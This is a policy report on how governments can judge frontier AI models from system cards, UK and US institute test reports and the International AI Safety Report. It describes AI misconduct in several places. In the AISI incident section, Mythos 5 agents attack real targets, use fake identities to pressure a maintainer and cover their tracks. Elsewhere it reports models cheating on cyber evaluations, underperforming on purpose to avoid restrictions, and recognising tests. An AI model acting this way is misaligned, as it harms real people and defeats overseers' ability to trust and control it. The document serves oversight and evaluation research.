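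For an open-weight model, the date the weights are published also matters to governments, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot warned in its release notes that the model might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. AISI and CAISI published joint test results on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the deadline for the weights, which gave governments a short time to read an outside assessment before the weights were due. This single release is little evidence of what other Chinese developers do.

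Governments that wait longer sometimes get better evidence. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) studied evaluations of topics such as fairness and environmental impact. Of the results that developers reported themselves, 1,302 (87 per cent) came out at release and 191 came out later. The later reports tended to be more comprehensive, but fairness results for GPT-3.5 took a year and a half to appear. The study describes these findings as preliminary because it had so few late reports. Still, officials will probably have to wait a long time for results on a topic missing from the system card.

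### Three working days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and published a 319-page system card for both models the same day. Suppose a ministry in Nairobi had to decide whether its staff could use Fable 5. If the card came out during American working hours, the ministry's first full day with it would be Wednesday. At two minutes a page, one official would need more than ten hours to read it and finish on Thursday.

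Anthropic revised the card on Thursday because it had changed how Fable handled requests about building frontier models. Few ministries make such requests, but the official would have had to read the changes to learn what they covered. The ministry also had questions that the card did not cover, such as how well the safeguards worked in Kiswahili. It had only Friday to get a reply from Anthropic, consult its lawyers and decide.

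At 5.21 pm on Friday in Washington (12.21 am on Saturday in Nairobi), Anthropic received the US order to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it was disabling both models for all customers. A ministry in Nairobi that had approved Fable 5 on Friday afternoon would have lost it before its staff returned to work.

Even careful reading would not have revealed this risk. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models could do the same and that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. This account comes from the company whose product the government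 had stopped. The US government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had added a new safeguard. That outcome is consistent with either an overreaction by the government or a real weakness that Anthropic had fixed.

The US government is also likely to learn about new models before other governments. An executive order of 2 June provides for voluntary previews of certain models before any other partner gets them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, notes that the threshold for including a model is classified. When Anthropic restored access, it promised designated American agencies expanded early access to its models and safeguards. The US government can also influence the release date. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A foreign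 government may therefore have to plan for a model without knowing when, or whether, its citizens will get it.

### When the model changes

The Fable 5 card stayed online while the model was unavailable, as Bike4Mind noted in its archived copy, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. A cyber agency could still use the card to learn what attackers might soon be able to do with a rival model, but it was of little use to a procurement office that could not buy the model.

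Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The underlying model was apparently the same, so the system card's results on maximum capability probably still applied, but its results on safeguards described a version that was no longer available. At launch, Anthropic had told customers that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It did not update this figure when it restored access, though a ministry that wanted Fable for software work needed a new one.

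The first version of the executive summary in Fable 5's card called the risk from misaligned behaviour "low". On 25 June, while the model was switched off, Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. An official who had saved the summary on the first day therefore had the wrong rating for Fable 5. In the card for its successor, Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic raised the assessment to "low". Only 84 days separated the two releases, and Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks of that time.

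Mamirov and colleagues write that developers rarely update their documentation after major capability updates or safety changes, though they offer this as background and did not count cases. Anthropic and OpenAI do revise their cards, but many of the changes they log are corrections and clarifications. For example, six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded the alignment section to stress that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

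When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it repeated only some of its tests. It released the new version on 6 May, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025)*, and updated the card three days later. The model's score rose from 70.4 to 75.6 per cent on a coding benchmark but fell from 86.7 to 83.0 on a mathematics test. Google reran part of its cybersecurity evaluation and checked child safety again. It gave no new results for biological weapons, AI research or deceptive behaviour.

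Google reasoned that its alert thresholds leave a safety margin. If a model stays below a threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next scheduled round of tests will not reach the dangerous level. This avoids much testing and is reasonable for a small update if capabilities grow gradually. A government has to trust that they do, because the card contains no measurements of the new version in those areas.

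The updated card also renamed the March version. Google had called it "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in April, but now called it "Experimental" and used "Preview" for the May version. A contract that referred to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" and cited the April card would then have used the May version's name but relied on evidence about the March version. A version number and a date would have prevented this.

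### Do regional delays give governments more time?

Some countries get models later than the United States does, which could give their officials time to study the system cards before the models arrive. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, provides the best evidence of these delays. It covers 375 releases by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. The EU got 11 per cent of these releases later than the United States or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7 per cent.

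In the most striking case, Europeans waited 71 days after the American launch for Anthropic's web app to offer Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model. If Anthropic published the card at the American launch, a European regulator would have had ten weeks to prepare before the model reached the app's users. But European developers could use the model through the API from the first day, so the regulator would have had no time to prepare for the products they built with it.

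Such delays are too irregular to plan around. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. No model that ranked highest at the time was delayed in Britain. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market.

Governments could not easily create this extra time on purpose. Of the 68 delays and non-releases, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and nine to other causes such as limited computing power or language support. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed a model, although the Act's rules for general-purpose AI became enforceable only after the study period. Companies held back products because they were unsure whether they could lawfully release them. They can't easily ignore the EU market,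 but they might never release a model in a small country that demanded a reading period. GovAI's data cover only the EU and the UK, so they don't show how companies treat Kenya or Peru.

### Why release day is late for a government

A system card published on release day comes early enough for customers, including governments, to read it before deciding whether to use the model. But a government must also prepare for criminals abroad using the model to attack its hospitals. It cannot delay those attacks, and it needs more time to prepare for them than to read the card.

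The response to Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long government warnings take. Australia issued its first notice after two days, India issued its advisory after 19, and Singapore sent its letter to critical infrastructure owners after 28. The recipients then had to find and repair their vulnerable systems. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April and published a card the same day, the documentation lag would have been zero, but all three warnings would still have come after attackers could buy the model.

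Anthropic published its evidence in April and released Fable 5, its first generally available model of the same class, on 9 June with safeguards against cyberattacks. That gave governments up to 63 days to prepare for Anthropic's public release. But they had at most four weeks before a comparable model appeared, because Singapore already considered GPT-5.5 comparable by 5 May. Even four weeks' notice is far more useful to a cyber agency than a card on release day, and governments got it only because Anthropic published its findings while access was still restricted.

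Developers have good reason not to publish a full card months before release, because the model isn't finished. Some outside testers also get access very late. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's collection of published testing periods, lists three working days for UK AISI with Claude Opus 4.6 and a week for CAISI. A card published before those tests would have lacked their results. Yet developers can know a good deal about a model's risks well before its release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before launch. Such early findings would be too provisional for a purchasing decision, but a cyber agency could use them to warn hospitals and power companies.

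Other sources do not reliably fill the gap. The International AI Safety Report is published on its own schedule, which is not tied to model releases. Government test reports can arrive quickly, as the Kimi K3 assessment did, but only if the testers have access to the model. Anthropic gave UK AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before its restricted release on 1 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Governments that relied on AISI's results therefore had only the developer's account in the first days after release.

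## What do published UK and US government tests add?

Government institutes have no product to sell, and they can often test versions of a model that customers cannot buy. Their published reports are therefore the closest thing most governments have to a second opinion on a developer's claims. But the institutes publish only some of what they test, and AISI's 2026 reports on particular models deal mostly with cyberattacks.

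### How a test becomes public

AISI and CAISI can test a closed model before release only if its developer agrees, because neither can compel a company to provide one. The developer also decides when access begins, which limits how much testing they can finish before release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. Tests that need manual work by specialists take one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, which add full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials with human participants, can take several weeks. By these estimates, the three working days AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 were enough for automated tests and little else.

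The institute gives its findings to the developer privately. If testers have found a way around a safeguard, the developer can fix it before release, which benefits users everywhere even if they never hear about it. The public may get a technical report or a shorter blog post from the institute, a passage in the developer's system card, or nothing. In a system card, the developer chooses what to emphasize. Anthropic, for example, printed AISI's sabotage figures for Claude Mythos 5 in the alignment chapter but left them out of the executive summary.

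Many tests lead to no public report on a named model. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed public evaluations at a time when AISI had also tested 22 unnamed models. All 22 were vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and testers got more than 62,000 harmful responses in 1.8 million attempts. A ministry choosing between two products can infer that both are probably vulnerable, but not which is safer. Some of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations covered unreleased models, which it could hardly describe in public.

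The British and American institutes jointly published the two detailed evaluations, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 a month later. Each covered several risks. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* summarises findings on an Anthropic model that evidently come from the first report. With access to bioinformatics tools, the model matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Publicly available jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases. An official could therefore learn that the same named product had both a dangerous ability and a weak safeguard.

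AISI's list of its posts shows no further report on a named commercial model for eleven months. In November 2025, AISI described tests for misaligned behaviour in three Claude models, one of which had not been released when it was tested. AISI began to publish more often in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### The Mythos Preview evaluation

UK AISI published its evaluation, which used two kinds of test, six days after Anthropic's announcement. One was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. AISI sorts these challenges into four levels of difficulty. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, averaged over five runs.

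Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion requires dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

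These results depend on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) AISI let the model read and write. AISI ended each attempt on the simulated network at 100 million tokens, and capped the harder challenges at 50 million and the easier ones at 2.5 million. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the network as it approached the limit, so AISI expects it would have done better with a higher one. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens might get better results than those published.

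Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them.

Ten attempts are also too few to give a precise success rate. Statisticians often express this uncertainty with a Wilson interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed result. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, the 95 per cent interval is

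(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or roughly 11 to 60 per cent. If AISI had run the same test thousands of times, Mythos Preview might have finished the attack in as few as one in nine attempts or as many as three in five.

This uncertainty hardly matters to a government deciding whether to warn hospitals, because even at a true success rate of 11 per cent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. It matters much more for comparisons between models. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The observed success rate had doubled, but the interval for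 6 in 10 runs from 31 to 83 per cent and overlaps widely with the earlier one, so chance could easily explain the difference.

In the May test, the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated industrial network, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. The result weakened a reassurance from Australia's cyber agency, which on 30 April, no more than three weeks earlier, had cited Mythos Preview's trouble with such networks as a sign that existing defences work.

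### From GPT-5.5 to Zero Energy

AISI reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April. On the hardest challenges, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Today. AISI had reported 73 per cent for Mythos Preview 17 days earlier, so it had probably changed the set of challenges or rerun the test. The difference between the two Mythos Preview scores is small but larger than the gap between the models, so a government that took 73 per cent from the first report and 71.4 per cent from the second would wrongly rank Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5.

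GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees skill at cyberattacks increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, governments should expect this skill in any strong general-purpose model, even if the developer doesn't advertise the model for security work.

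AISI also measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend by a wide margin and began to exceed what AISI's tests could measure.

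AISI had to build harder networks, which it designed in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models found a way through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

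GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The Wilson interval for the success rate is 76 to 100 per cent, so a low true rate is very unlikely under these conditions. However, the conditions favoured the model because AISI had disabled its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start.

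*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. AISI's evaluation also gives other governments some independent support for OpenAI's September rating of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyberattacks. They had been unable to check that rating, which OpenAI based mainly on attacks on products it would not name. But nobody was defending Zero Energy, so AISI's result does not explain why the security company Irregular saw every attack on a fully hardened target fail. The result also came 89 days after the first customers received GPT-6 Astra.

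In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model can be wrongly scored as successful if it gets the flag, the string that marks a task as solved, without carrying out the intended attack. Testers can catch this by reading the record of what the model did. Foreign readers usually see only the final scores, so they also have to trust AISI to have caught any cheating.

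### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has also published evaluations of Chinese models, which it can often test without a developer's help because the weights are public. In its September 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

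In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI conducted a narrower joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, the public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that OpenAI also used for GPT-6 Astra. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model must progress from crashing the program to running code of its own choice on the target, which amounts to taking it over.

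Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. The score measures progress through the intermediate stages of an attack, not the share of attacks that worked. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, whereas the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Chance does not plausibly explain a gap that large, since even the upper end of the Wilson interval for 0 out of 41 is below 9 per cent.

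The institutes' main finding was that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the frontier. On the simulated network, it completed far fewer steps on average than the leading American models, but it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. A cyber agency in Nairobi or Lima may care more about that single success. It became public only 14 weeks after AISI reported the first completion by any model, and Kimi K3's weights were about to become available to anyone. The model's safeguards also did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

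The scores overstate how much help customers of the public American models would get with an attack, because the institutes switched off those models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability. The institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of the way it was hosted. They also place models on a general scale of cyber capability, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. For a model that solves half of a set of similar tasks, 400 more points would raise that share to about 91 per cent. Kimi K3's position on the scale is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than that of the other models.

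A government might also worry that an American agency would be inclined to find Chinese models inferior, especially an agency whose tasks include opposing foreign regulation of American technology. The British institute's involvement reduces this concern, and so does the choice of test, because any laboratory with enough hardware can download Kimi K3 and run ExploitBench on it. Outsiders cannot check the Mythos Preview results this way.

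### Six models and mostly one risk

Between April and early December 2026, AISI published reports mainly about six of the year's frontier models, one of them jointly with CAISI.

| Model | Public government report | Main risk covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, with newer results in May | Cyberattacks |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Cyberattacks |
| Kimi K3 | July, by both institutes | Cyberattacks |
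| Claude Mythos 5 | August and October | Unauthorised actions by agents |
| GPT-6 Astra | September and December | Unauthorised actions by agents; cyberattacks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Cyberattacks |

This count excludes AISI's general comparison of open and closed models, and any model that appears only for comparison, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in the Zero Energy test. All six come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Moonshot. AISI's listed posts up to 26 October include no report on a Google or xAI model, but AISI may have tested models from these companies without publishing a report. Google has said that the institute tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the two have a research agreement.

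None of the six has a public government report on biological or chemical weapons, although AISI works on both. In October it published two posts on biology, but they covered specialised protein models and whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools. AISI may be reluctant to publish details that could help someone make a weapon. A government that wants to check OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra falls short of "Critical" for biological weapons therefore has no AISI report to compare it with.

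The published tests help buyers even less. AISI has studied topics closer to buyers' needs, such as chatbot flattery and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI in five languages. But it has published no report on, for example, how well a particular 2026 model answers medical questions in Spanish or responds to a distressed child.

### Why there is no pass or fail

AISI and CAISI report measurements and leave it to readers to decide whether a model is safe enough. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe. Much of the difficulty is that a failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model that completes a task certainly has the ability to do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt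 or more tokens. If AISI had given Mythos Preview a "pass" for industrial systems in April, it would have had to reverse that verdict after its own results in May.

Judging whether a model is too dangerous would also require a threshold. In 2024 AISI said it had begun work on this and hoped eventually to define in advance which results would count as too dangerous. Its Mythos Preview evaluation and the Kimi K3 assessment contain no such threshold. A single threshold would be hard to apply to every country, because the same skill at breaking into weakly defended networks is more dangerous to a country whose hospitals run old, unpatched systems.

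Voluntary access may be another reason, though AISI does not give it as one. A company whose model had failed publicly might not submit its next model. AISI describes itself as a "constructive partner" to developers, and it would be hard to be a judge as well. A regulator abroad can therefore cite an institute's measurement as evidence, but has to choose and defend its own threshold for blocking a model.

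### AISI's incident and pause

The supply of these reports was unreliable in the second half of 2026, starting with an accident at AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks, for which the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

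In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

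The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and noticed the behaviour on 28 July only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped the runs within about an hour. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so that the challenge appeared to the agent to have no solution within the permitted limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs with the correct instructions, so the error is only part of the explanation.

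The incident produced evidence that no system card had contained. In June, AISI had found that Mythos 5 sabotaged safety research only when testers had planted the beginnings of sabotage, but nobody had planted anything of the kind in July. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often. For a government that uses AI agents for its own software, these results show that an agent may behave harmfully even when it believes it is in a simulation.

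AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. AISI did some work on Astra in September, including simulations in which the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models, but it did not publish the Zero Energy results until December.

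### The dispute over British access

According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before the model's release on 1 September, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Comparable American organisations did get access.

A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic had said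 in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible.

The aim is understandable, since a new model may find flaws in American systems that their owners would like to fix first. But the arrangement delays every government that depends on Britain's results. If AISI can begin only when American testers have finished, it may have to publish after release or fit its work into the days left before it. A short delay may do little harm when a model's release is restricted, as with Mythos 5.1, but attackers could be using a model on general sale before the first British result appears.

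On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The press reports of the request and its reversal were 17 days apart, but the dates of the decisions are not public. If the request was already in force when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented on the reversal.

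The episode affected the two developers differently. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days after the release of Mythos 5.1. The card included results from AISI, so AISI had received the model early. AISI has since been able to test GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, which an ordinary customer could not do. AISI's December report on Zero Energy contains no results for Anthropic's models, and AISI writes only that it expects to test models from other developers in the future.

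## Can the International AI Safety Report inform a deployment decision?

The International AI Safety Report reviews other people's published research, so producing it requires neither early access from a company nor permission from the US government. The report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second and current edition is by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

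More than 30 people wrote the International AI Safety Report, most of them from universities, research institutes and think tanks. An advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft. The published list of panel members includes Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile, Indonesia, the Philippines and China, but not the United States. Britain provides the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home (UK government, 2025). Part of the secretariat works at AISI and the rest at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

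Outside specialists read the early drafts. The panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society then review a combined draft. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models and documents the report discusses. At this stage, a company can correct a misreading of its system card or argue for gentler wording, and an outsider cannot tell from the final text which happened. But the writers decide which comments to accept. The rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final word and allow panel members who still disagree to have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

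The report is meant to help policymakers with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A Kenyan minister therefore cannot cite it as Kenya's position, even though Kenya has a nominee on the panel.

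The International AI Safety Report doesn't give any individual model an overall rating either. It lists twelve language models as examples and charts the scores of leading systems on various tests.

### How old is the evidence?

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, the date of PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). If the cut-off was 30 November, the most recent evidence was 65 days old at publication. The newest models it discusses include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2.

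The report contains no evidence about Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 was released on 1 September 2026, 275 days after the report's cut-off and 210 days after its publication. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September. AISI published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, a year and a day after the cut-off.

The report's team anticipated this problem. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) explained why they would publish shorter "key updates" between editions. The first, on capabilities, appeared on 15 October (Australian Department of Industry, *First key update*, 2025), and the second, on safeguards and risk management, on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, *Second key update*, 2025). Both updated the 2025 edition and came out before the current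 one. No key update seems to have appeared since February 2026, so a government that wants the report's assessment of the autumn models will probably have to wait for the next edition.

Some of the report's statements about what AI cannot do are now out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage cyberattacks. The Zero Energy results showed a year later that this was no longer true. The report also gave breaking encryption as an example of a task that needed abilities AI systems lacked, which is hard to maintain after the December cryptography disclosures. Both statements may have been fair summaries of the evidence in November 2025.

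An official can still use the older findings with some care. A reported ability is best read as a minimum, because newer models can probably do at least as much. Reported error rates are more likely to be too high than too low for a new model, though nobody can tell by how much without testing it. The report's observations about testing itself are less out of date. For example, the International AI Safety Report warned that models were getting better at recognising tests, and AISI's later measurements of Claude models were consistent with this.

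The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a newer assessment, a preliminary report, on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covers seven areas, including health, education, agriculture, human rights and child safety, which are closer to most ministries' work than frontier risks are. The panel can also respond to events, as it did on 21 September with a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to Wright's *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (2026), the brief found that agents given a seemingly harmless task can set dangerous sub-goals of their own and try to hide what they have done. In February, Bengio and colleagues had described most behaviour of this kind as rudimentary and confined to laboratory experiments.

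Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. When the two reports agree, a government has less than two separate judgements.

### Test results and ordinary use

The report's most useful idea for a government that reads system cards is the "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be after release.

Tests often make a model look more useful than it is. Leading models pass medical exams, but in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions. In another, experienced programmers believed AI was speeding up their work when it was slowing them down on complex tasks. Test questions that appear in a model's training data can also inflate its scores, and most developers neither track nor disclose this contamination.

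Tests of dangerous abilities can overstate or understate what a model can do. One AI system finished in the top 3 per cent of a hacking contest for secondary-school students but solved nothing in a professional one, so the first result alone would have exaggerated the threat. Outside testers who gave some models better supporting software reportedly found more skill at cyberattacks than the tests before release had measured. In some experiments, models also scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. A ministry buying a chatbot should therefore discount high scores, and a cyber agency should be slow to treat low scores as evidence that a model is safe.

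The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that it depends on developers for information. It says that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and even less about models that companies use only internally. It accepts that companies need to protect some trade secrets. But a review of published research cannot fill these gaps, however many experts work on it, and Bengio and colleagues have no power to demand the missing information.

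### Where three of the report's claims come from

The report's numbered references let a reader trace each claim to its source. Many of these references have an asterisk, which appears to mark work from AI companies.

One of the International AI Safety Report's central claims is that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. All five references for this claim are developers' documents, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Developers are a natural source for what they decided, but much of the evidence about the danger itself also comes from them. A chart comparing models with experts on weapons-related tests uses figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The only trial cited as finding that AI substantially helped people with stand-in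 tasks for acquiring a biological weapon is Anthropic's. The section on biological and chemical risks cites one Anthropic document on Claude Opus 4, probably the system card, eight times.

The section does include outside evidence, such as a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Even this study is not entirely separate from the system cards, because it probably used the SecureBio virology questions that OpenAI and Anthropic now use in their own tests.

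The report's best-known figure on cyberattacks is more independent, because it comes from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. An AI system in the contest found 77 per cent of the software flaws. The executive summary describes these as flaws "present in real software", but the chapter explains that the organisers had planted them. The system also found some accidental flaws, but nobody can calculate what share it found because the total is unknown. An official who quoted only the summary would overstate the result.

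Evidence that criminals and states already use AI in attacks depends more on companies. In one case, a developer reported that attackers had used its model to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion. Outsiders generally don't have the developer's records of what its users did. Bengio and colleagues also caution that incident reports rarely show whether AI caused a rise in attacks.

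Bengio and colleagues support the claim that models can recognise tests with developers' documents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and three sources from outside evaluators. The examples they print are passages from o3's chain of thought about whether it is being tested. The evaluators probably needed OpenAI's cooperation to read the chain of thought. Their analysis can still be independent, but other researchers could not easily repeat it without the same access.

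### Counting the same evidence twice

If a system card, an AISI report and the International AI Safety Report all describe the same danger, a minister would naturally take their agreement as strong confirmation, even though all three may rely on one test. AISI's results also appear in system cards, and the International AI Safety Report cites both AISI and system cards. Its chart on whether models could copy themselves to new computers, for instance, uses AISI's data.

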